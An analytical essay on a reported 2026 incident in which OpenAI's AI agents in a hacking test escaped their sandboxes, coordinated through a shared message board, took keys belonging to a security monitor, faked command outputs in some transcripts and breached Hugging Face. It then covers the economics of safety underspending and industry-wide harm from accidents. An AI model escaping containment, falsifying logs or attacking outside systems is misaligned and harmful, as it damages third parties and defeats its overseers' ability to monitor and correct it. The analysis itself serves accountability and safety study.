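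The absence of monitoring is harder to defend. A model of this kind writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI had programs that checked this reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm does not make a model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have used one without defeating the purpose of the tests.

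OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour. Nobody knows how well the early July version would have done, but the agents discussed their plans so openly that even a mediocre monitor might have detected something.

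A careful team could also have found a hazard in the test before running it. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators say that some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI gave these tasks to a model it had trained to be unusually persistent, and allowed some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A team doing a hazard analysis would have asked what a persistent agent does when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

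The agents' ability to communicate made every other weakness worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. If the sandboxes are truly separate, the usual result of such a success is one agent on the loose. If the agents can leave one another messages, the first to succeed can tell the rest, and hundreds may follow. That is a common-cause failure, and it came about because the supposedly isolated agents all used the same internal service for installing software.

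The monitoring of OpenAI's own network had a similar weakness. On 19 July agents got into a store of 956 passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report does not claim that agents used these to keep the tool from detecting their activity, but the tool was not an independent safeguard if the agents it monitored could get its keys.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It has a point, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in commercial software, and the company had tested the sandbox beforehand. No hazard analysis would have listed those particular flaws, but an analyst can ask what would happen if some unknown flaw compromised the shared service. By 5 July OpenAI had a real example, because agents had just taken control of that service. The report's main security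 lesson amounts to defence in depth, which has long been standard in nuclear engineering.

### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about OpenAI's engineering in this case comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour and excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

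They accepted no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, which they needed to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Their report therefore cannot serve as an independent verdict on OpenAI's rigour, though none of this casts doubt on its findings about the agents.

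The two reports also leave open whether the records themselves can be trusted. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had replaced the real result of a command with a fake one. The cases they noticed were small experiments, and the two statements may concern different logs. Even so, an investigator would want to settle the matter before relying on the logs, as with a flight recorder after an air crash.

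A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board is the US agency that investigates air crashes, and airlines cannot limit the questions it examines. METR itself wants fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably work, and might take months.

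### Warnings from employees

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The Times has seen the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say no additional security measures followed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints the article.

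OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it keeps improving its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster".

In their emails, the two employees complained of poor monitoring during tests. OpenAI has since admitted to much the same gap, saying that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests in question. This makes it hard to dismiss the two as disgruntled staff.

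There are limits to what the emails prove. The Times does not report that the employees warned about ExploitGym in particular, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so its tests were not holding up a launch. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the others came to nothing. (The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses.)

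In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wants OpenAI's management replaced and compares the incident to the Ford Pinto, a car whose maker was accused of knowingly selling it with a dangerous fuel tank. This goes further than the evidence. The emails suggest that executives put the schedule ahead of better monitoring, but they do not show that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

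People outside OpenAI had trouble with its reporting channels too. In July the security firm Hacktron told the company that it had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Their report made no progress until one of them contacted friends at OpenAI.

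David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued more broadly in The Atlantic in October 2026 that working by trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and said he had met no colleague with a background in aviation safety or reactor operation. The summer's events fit his first point well, because OpenAI repaired the service on 5 July only after agents had exploited it, and the agents then found another flaw. His second point is weaker evidence, since one employee meets only some of his colleagues and a company can learn from reactor operators without hiring them.

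### Failures at other companies

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Times. At Anthropic, this happened because staff had set up tests wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations, in tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, so at least one mistake went undisclosed for about three months.

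A wrongly configured test is in one way more worrying than what happened at OpenAI, where an agent did something difficult by finding an unknown flaw in commercial software. In a badly configured sandbox, an agent may only have to use a connection that somebody forgot to close, a mistake that a checklist or a trial run might have caught.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI. He accused the company of very bad security and sloppy training, but said other companies were not much better. The Times counts a dozen or so incidents involving OpenAI's systems, more than are known for any other company. That count is a poor measure of comparative rigour, because companies will find more incidents if they run more tests and search their records harder, and may find none if they keep poor records.

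Still, four of the leading developers had the same kind of failure, and all of them found out late. That is hard to blame on one careless team. These cases are also a selected sample, because successful containment doesn't make the news and nobody has published how many such tests ended without trouble.

### Disclosure and repair

The companies' defenders can point out that OpenAI ran these tests to learn how dangerous its models were before selling them. A company that cared nothing for safety could have skipped the tests and had no incident to explain. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in the day after discovering it, and later published a detailed chronology that includes its own mistakes and that much of the case against it relies on. OpenAI also gave outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

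OpenAI paused some of its work and also changed its practice. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the break-in. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who may halt a run and who may approve its restart.

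Disclosure has been less complete than this suggests. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly review of AI news, says that OpenAI chose not to disclose an earlier "Wiki Incident", and that knowing about it changes how one reads the timeline. In late September, a separate group of engineers and researchers reported further behaviour from the July incident, such as agents trying to send messages to Anthropic's model Claude.

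The repairs have not fully worked either. That same month OpenAI revealed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of older records found other cases that had gone unnoticed. A better monitoring programme should find old cases at first, so the rising count is partly a sign of improvement. But the new escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its containment under the industry's scrutiny, so it can't be explained by better monitoring.

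### Too little by what standard?

Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at the security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about security. OpenAI therefore looks fairly ordinary among young software companies, which suffer break-ins regularly. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws that the agents could exploit.

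OpenAI's performance is harder to judge against its own policies. It already had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but it is only now adding a procedure for models that misbehave. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may therefore have broken no rule. Judging companies by their own policies also favours those whose policies demand little. OpenAI did fall short of its own practice elsewhere, because it protected its customers with safeguards and monitoring that it did not extend to its riskiest tests. OpenAI says that the incident "should never have occurred".

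AI companies fall furthest short when compared with other hazardous industries. A refinery that found intruders in its control system on 5 July would be unlikely to restart on 7 July without knowing how they had been coordinating. Those industries did have decades to acquire their habits, whereas agents able to do this are very new. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has recommended the industrial standard, so it is not only hostile outsiders who want it applied to AI.

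The standard in premise 1 is instead whether the discipline matches the danger. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make possible loss-of-control incidents, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. By that estimate of the stakes, OpenAI's discipline was too low, and it should not have let the test of 27 June run on. If the worst such a test could do was expose some private data, OpenAI's practice in June was careless but no scandal, and the repairs since then may be roughly in proportion.

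The evidence of shortcomings is strong for containment and incident response at OpenAI in mid-2026, and weaker for the other three companies, whose failures are publicly known in much less detail. It is weakest for products already on sale. In OpenAI's early experiments after the incident, the safeguards in its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But customers use those products far more than anyone runs hacking tests, so even a much lower rate of misconduct could cause many incidents.

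## Why a company may spend too little on safety

A company can leave gaps like the missing monitoring in OpenAI's July tests even if nobody there is foolish or indifferent to danger. Part of the explanation is economic, since outsiders may bear much of the harm from an accident. Busy organisations also misjudge risks that they would gladly pay to avoid.

### How much care pays for itself

Economists who study accidents usually start from a model like the one in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the accident happens, the company loses L. Care affects only the probability of the accident and not its size, and the victims can do nothing to protect themselves. A company that wants the lowest expected cost chooses the x that minimises

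x + p(x) × L.

It therefore keeps spending for as long as another dollar of care reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

Suppose that p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x), where x is spending on care in billions of dollars. With no spending, the probability of an accident is 10%, and each billion spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If an accident causes a loss of L billion dollars, the last dollar of care pays for itself when 0.1·e^(−x) × L = 1. The best spending is then ln(L/10) and the remaining probability is 1/L, so both depend on whose losses L includes.

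| Losses counted | L ($ billion) | Best spending ($ billion) | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 30 | 1.1 | 3.3% |
| The whole AI industry's | 330 | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| The industry's and the public's | 1,330 | 4.9 | 0.075% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and the losses to others are larger than in the first example so that the effect is easier to see.

A company that spends only $1.1 billion on safety is acting in its own interest. Spending another $2.4 billion, for a total of $3.5 billion, would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.9 billion, but would reduce its competitors' expected losses by $9.1 billion. The public has even more at stake. Spending $3.8 billion beyond the initial $1.1 billion would reduce the expected loss to everyone together from $44 billion to $1 billion.

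The gap gets wider if care is less effective. If each billion dollars spent on care removed only about a tenth of the remaining risk, the company would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it only 30 cents. A planner who counted everyone's losses would spend about $26 billion. So a company may be right that a precaution is poor value for its shareholders even when the public badly needs it.

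### Harm larger than the company

The traditional remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it does. If it expected to pay the full $1,330 billion, it would choose to spend $4.9 billion on safety. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will treat that prospect as a possible loss of $30,000. Lawyers call such a person or company judgment proof.

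If the company is worth $100 billion, any harm beyond that amount does not affect its decision. It spends $2.3 billion and leaves a 1% risk of an accident, about thirteen times the level that would be best for everyone, and it would do the same if the accident could cost $10 trillion. A company worth less than $10 billion would spend nothing. A small firm with a dangerous model may therefore be more worrying than a large one with the same model.

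Limited liability can also lead companies to take on work that they should not do. Shavell describes a utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If the utility had to pay for the full expected harm, it might not build the plant. Likewise, an AI company might train a model that it would not train if it bore all the risk.

The liability rule also affects how much reason a company has to be careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees it from liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. In the example above, a company under strict liability would spend $4.9 billion only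 if it were worth $1,330 billion. Under the negligence rule, it would need to be worth only about $490 billion. But a court can apply the negligence rule well only if it knows what proper care is. A court may be able to determine this for a sandbox, but nobody can yet say what proper care means for a model's behaviour in general.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI company worth $800 billion and an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. Baker was answering the policy writer Dean Ball, who had argued that companies have "little incentive" to prevent harm far beyond what they could pay. Baker agrees that this leads companies to spend too little on safety, but thinks the shortfall can be estimated. He assumes that the company would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion, since much of its value is goodwill. Under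 his assumptions about how quickly safety spending reduces the risk, the company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million.

Both sums are tiny for such a company because Baker assumes that the risk is small and cheap to reduce, so the proportions are more informative. The company ignores more than nine-tenths of the harm but still spends over a third of the ideal amount, because the first precautions reduce the risk most. The risk that remains is 12.5 times too high.

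Economists have found that limited liability can sometimes make a company too careful. If an accident bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions effectively come at a slight discount. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot make a company too careful when precautions only limit the damage from an accident. It can when precautions make an accident less likely, but the discount is about as large as the probability of the accident, so it hardly matters when that probability is only a few per cent.

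### Racing against other companies

Competition can make a company less careful even if it would lose everything in an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

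A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Neither more nor less safety pays when the gain equals the cost, which gives

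s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero. Better information can raise the risk. If enmity is still 1 and the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a close rival behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers publish their models' test scores, so they are probably closer to this case than to complete ignorance.

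These percentages are not a forecast for the AI industry. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each increase in safety slows a company by the same amount. Real companies release one AI system after another, and a company that comes second can still sell a great deal. Much safety work, such as closing a forgotten connection in a sandbox, also slows a company down very little. Still, the model shows that fear of a disaster is not enough to keep competitors careful if they fear losing the race almost as much.

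Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, reach a similar result with looser assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are close together, and that money and time spent on responsible development could have gone into speed. To examine a bad case, they also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They don't assume the race has an end, because companies may be trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely.

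In one account, a company cuts its safety work to move up in the race. Its rivals fall behind and cut theirs too. They all end up roughly where they started, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem because each company gains by being careless, even though every company would prefer that all of them were careful.

Suppose that two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and its careless rival gets 12. Each company gets 2 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and get 4 instead of 10.

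Now suppose that fines or lost customers reduce the 12 to 9. A company that expects its rival to be careful will then do better by being careful too. If q is the probability that the rival is careful, care is the better choice when

10q + 2(1 − q) > 9q + 4(1 − q),

which means when q is above two-thirds. The companies now have a problem of trust, which they can do something about. They can let others check their work, for example, or make their intentions public. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

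Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies gain a lot if all of them are careful, a careful company loses little if others are careless, a careless company gains little from others' care, and all of them suffer badly if none is careful. The last condition is close to Bhardwaj's image of companies as one another's hostages.

Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't usually compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, developers have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm falls on third parties. They also concede that the advantage of being first may be weak. Companies that arrive later can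 learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets they do better than the pioneer. If that is true of AI, companies have much less reason to cut corners for speed.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai argue in *The social dilemma in AI development* (2021) that employees can face a similar problem to companies. A company that develops AI ethically on its own may lose ground, and a developer who refuses unethical work may lose her job to someone who will do it. They acknowledge that ethical development can sometimes be a selling point, but their argument depends only on it being a clear disadvantage in some cases.

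### When managers misjudge the risk

So far we have assumed that the company knows how dangerous its work is. Suppose instead that the managers in the first example believe the risk without precautions is 1%, when it is really 10%. They spend nothing, because the first dollar spent on precautions seems to save only 30 cents. The company's expected loss is $3 billion. If it had known the true risk, it would have spent $1.1 billion and still faced an expected loss of $1 billion, for a total of $2.1 billion. This is a false economy in the strict sense, because the company itself is worse off.

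Managers can underestimate a risk because nobody sees the accidents that good work prevents. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, they did more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why programmes for improving how people work so often fail.

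Repenning and Sterman explain the failures with a simple model of what they call a capability trap. A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how capable its methods and equipment are. When it falls behind, it can work longer or improve its methods, but improvement takes time and at first reduces output. The team can also skip maintenance and training. That raises output immediately, because machines don't break down the day after someone skips an inspection. Months later, capability has declined, the team is further behind, and it has even less time for maintenance.

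Managers may even think the pressure is working. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who wants six more hours of productive work per person each week. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the extra output, credits all six hours to harder work, and so overestimates the added effort by a factor of three. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because they all hid their problems, hoping somebody else's would come out first. Meanwhile, promotions go to people who rescue troubled projects.

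A frontier developer could easily fall into the same trap. An engineer who closes a gap in a sandbox will probably never learn whether an agent would have used it, while her colleagues will remember whoever stays up all weekend to contain a break-in. The comparison has limits, since Repenning and Sterman studied production and quality, not safety. A factory's decline eventually appears in its output figures, but a sandbox can get less secure for a year without affecting any figure that managers look at. The trap may therefore be even harder to notice at an AI company.

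People can also come to accept a danger when early failures do no harm. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. Rubber seals kept hot gas inside the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after several flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and they and their managers found technical reasons to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned against launching in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

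Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA's managers mostly followed their procedures, but each safe return slightly shifted what counted as normal. She did not think they had knowingly risked the crew's lives. OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let its test continue resembles this, because nothing bad had yet come of the agents' misbehaviour. But Vaughan described decisions that accumulated over years, while OpenAI's warnings came within weeks. Some of those warnings did not reach the people in charge, so poor communication may explain the decision as much as habit does.

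*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI field has become used to extreme risk, and considers this and wishful thinking more important than financial incentives. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25%. Bridge engineers, it says, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure in fifty years. However, Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what other companies do, so he could believe it and still think that his own company reduces the danger.

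A third account explains how a company can drift towards an accident although nobody chooses to take a larger risk. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as moving within three limits. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the work becomes too much for its staff beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and workers find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the work towards the third. A company sees its costs every month and people notice when they are tired, but nobody can see exactly where the safety limit lies.

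Rasmussen thought that defence in depth could make this drift worse. If three safeguards separate an agent from the internet, neglecting one has no visible effect. The people responsible for each can save time by relying on the other two, until all three have weakened. Blaming the last person to make a mistake then misses the cause, because people in every workplace depart from written rules to get their work done.

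Simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduce the drift that Rasmussen described. They show that his explanation is coherent, but not that any AI company is drifting. The closest evidence of drift at an AI company is the emailed warning about poor monitoring at OpenAI, which executives reportedly answered by pointing to the release schedule. Rasmussen had this kind of pressure in mind, but one email exchange can't show a trend.

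### Reasons to expect more care

Limited liability is a much weaker explanation for underspending on safety at the largest companies than at small ones, because the largest have more to lose. If an accident would wipe out an $800 billion company, then in the first model the company spends $4.4 billion and leaves a 0.125% risk. That spending is close to the $4.9 billion that would be best for everyone, although the remaining risk is two-thirds higher than it would be if the company spent that much.

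But this depends on how much the accident would cost the company, not on how much the company is worth. If its managers expect to lose $30 billion and recover, they will spend $1.1 billion however high the share price is. Managers who expect to leave before an accident happens may care even less. The objection holds for disasters that would clearly destroy the company, provided its leaders believe one could happen to them.

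Unsafe products also tend to sell badly. If a product mainly hurts its users, they can stop buying it, and the more dangerous it is, the sooner they will stop. A passenger who thinks a flight is too risky can stay at home. On this view, accidents with a technology are unlikely to do great harm overall unless they hurt people who never chose to use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

This is a good reason to expect care with failures that customers experience and can trace to the product, such as a coding agent that deletes their files. It gave OpenAI little reason to protect Hugging Face, which was not taking part in the tests. Customers may also accept a dangerous product if it is valuable enough. During the Cold War the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air even though several crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governed Greenland,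 shared the danger but could not make the aircraft safer. Those were military decisions with no customers involved, but a business that expects AI to put it ahead of its competitors might also tolerate a lot of risk to other people.

The small number of frontier developers may also reduce underspending on safety. Suppose an accident costs the industry $330 billion, split equally among all companies, whoever caused it. With eleven companies, each would lose $30 billion in an accident, so each spends $1.1 billion on care and has a 3.3% risk of causing one. With four, each would lose $82.5 billion, so each spends $2.1 billion and its risk is 1.2%. If accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of at least one accident falls from 31% to 5%.

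That objection fails if customers leave the company that had the accident for its competitors, because each competitor gains more when there are few of them. Close competition can also weaken it. Armstrong and colleagues find that having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, but Askell and colleagues expect closely matched companies to find cooperation harder, since a small shortcut may be enough to take the lead. The objection is most convincing when there are few companies, an accident hurts all of them, and none is about to overtake another. Even then, it accounts only for the industry's losses. A single company that owned the entire industry would stop spending on safety at $3.5 billion, leaving the risk four times as high as the level that is best when the public's losses are also counted.

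## Whether one company's accident harms its whole industry

Having few frontier developers makes each of them more careful only if an accident at one hurts the others. An accident can cause losses at other companies (spillover), for example when customers stop trusting the whole industry or a new law binds every company in it. It can also bring rivals new business (competitive gain). The same accident can do both, so premise 3 depends on which effect is larger.

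Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year and its rivals together sell $60 billion. After the developer has an accident, customers withdraw $10 billion of business from it. If 80% of that business goes to the rivals, but they lose 5% of their own sales because customers give up on AI, they gain $8 billion and lose $3 billion, a net gain of $5 billion. If only 30% goes to the rivals and they lose 10% of their own sales, they gain $3 billion and lose $6 billion, a net loss of $3 billion. New rules that raised every company's costs would hurt the rivals in both cases.

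### Measuring the effect with share prices

Nobody can observe those flows of customers directly, so economists usually look at share prices. An event study compares what the shares did around the date of an accident with what the rest of the market would lead one to expect. From a few months or years of earlier prices, the researcher estimates, for each company,

expected return = α + β × market return,

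where β is how strongly the shares usually move with the market and α is their average drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

If a utility has a β of 0.8 and an α close to zero, its shares should fall 0.8% when the market falls 1% on the day of an accident. If they fall 3.8%, the abnormal return is −3%. The researcher adds up each company's abnormal returns over several days or weeks, then averages the totals across companies. A negative average for the rivals means investors expect spillover to exceed competitive gain, and a positive one means the reverse.

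The method measures investors' expectations at the time, which may be wrong. It is also less reliable for an industry than for a single company, because all the rivals are measured from the same date, so the effect of any other industry news that week looks like an effect of the accident. A longer period includes slow consequences such as new regulations, but also more unrelated news.

### Three Mile Island

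At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that it had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

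A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same builder, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The physical harm to the public was very small. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) reports that federal experts at the time estimated that someone standing half a mile from the plant for the first six days would have received at most about 80 millirems of radiation, against a yearly limit of 500. They expected less than one extra fatal cancer among everyone living within fifty miles. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, but he wrote independently and criticises the agency. For several days, however, officials feared a hydrogen explosion and contradicted one another in public,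 and the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave. A Hollywood thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant had opened twelve days before the accident.

Support for new nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977, twenty months before the Three Mile Island accident, to 46% in April 1979, just after it, according to often-quoted polls by the New York Times and CBS. Harris polled much closer to the accident and found a smaller fall, from 57% in October 1978 to 52% in the week after it. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap between the two results, but support had probably been slipping before the accident. Gallup found that 65% of Americans opposed closing the reactors then in operation.

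However, public opinion of nuclear power kept worsening. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding it, according to Just Security. Support took decades to return. WHYY's *As the Trump administration and major tech companies promote nuclear energy* cites a recent Gallup poll in which 61% were in favour, the most in over ten years.

Investors marked down the whole electricity industry after the accident at Three Mile Island. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, studied 83 utilities. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, gives their results after five weeks: the average utility had lost 4% of its value, those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power 6.6%, and those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox 6.9%. If the 83 utilities had all been the same size,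 their combined loss would have equalled the entire value of more than three of them.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt disagree. In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1983), they followed share prices for sixty weeks before and after the accident and found a negligible effect on other utilities, with or without reactors. Only the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, did badly, and even its loss was not statistically significant in a second test that allowed for changes in how risky the shares were.

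That result suggests that the test was weak, since GPU had cut its dividend and was warning of bankruptcy. The weekly returns of the nuclear utilities varied by about 2.1% after the accident, so the average over sixty weeks is uncertain by about 2.1/√60, or 0.27%. On this rough calculation, the average weekly abnormal return would have had to be about twice that to stand out from chance, which adds up to more than 30% over the period, so the test could not have detected a loss of 4% or 7%.

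A companion paper, *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, describes a nuclear accident as a risk specific to one firm, which should matter little to an investor with a diversified portfolio. That may well be true, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose whole business is in the affected industry.

American utilities lost value again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, although the Soviet reactor was very different in design from theirs. Aktar finds an average abnormal loss of 2.1% over about three days across 99 utilities. Utilities with no nuclear plants lost almost nothing, while those building a nuclear plant lost 4.5% and those already in trouble with regulators lost 5.6%. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no clear difference. Investors therefore seem to have worried mainly about what regulators would do to American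 plants, and less about the chance that one would explode.

The owner's costs at Three Mile Island kept growing. By 1983 the cleanup was estimated at $975 million, and the undamaged reactor next door did not restart until 1985. Nader, in *'Incident' Costly*, put the total cost to consumers and taxpayers at $8 billion or more. He was the country's best-known opponent of nuclear power, which is a reason for some caution, but if his figure is even roughly right, most of the cost lay outside the cleanup.

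### A decline that began before the accident

Walker's figures for reactor orders make it hard to believe the usual story that Three Mile Island ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States.

| Years | Reactors ordered in the US | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 | 2 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 | 23 |
| 1971–1973 | 106 | 35 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 | 3 |

The energy crisis of late 1973 was the immediate cause of the collapse. Higher fuel prices drained the utilities' finances, inflation made borrowing expensive, and a weak economy slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Reactors suffered more than coal plants because they cost more to build. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 nuclear projects under way or planned, and cancelled nine. A year before the accident, Business Week wrote that the nuclear industry might collapse within a decade.

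About 92% of the fall in reactor orders, from the boom of 1971–1973 to none at all, came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. The accident can account for at most the remaining 8%. This limit is crude and may understate the effect. Without the accident, orders might have recovered when the economy did. The accident also did more damage to plants already under construction than to new orders, as regulators tightened safety rules and held up the certification of finished plants. Fear of accidents had also contributed to the earlier decline, because opponents had been delaying projects in court and at licensing hearings since the late 1960s.

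Just Security cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. Construction follows orders by several years, so unless the analysis allowed for this delay, the 72% would include part of a collapse that started in 1973, before the accident. France kept opening new reactors throughout the 1980s. The accident probably did more to keep an already weakened American industry from recovering than to cause its decline.

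### Bhopal and gene therapy

The size of a disaster does not decide how far the harm spreads, or the chemical industry would have suffered far more than the nuclear one. In December 1984 a pesticide plant belonging to the American company Union Carbide leaked a highly poisonous gas over the Indian city of Bhopal. At least 2,000 people died, and later counts were much higher. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, found that Union Carbide's shares had an abnormal loss of over 32% after eleven trading days and 26% after twenty.

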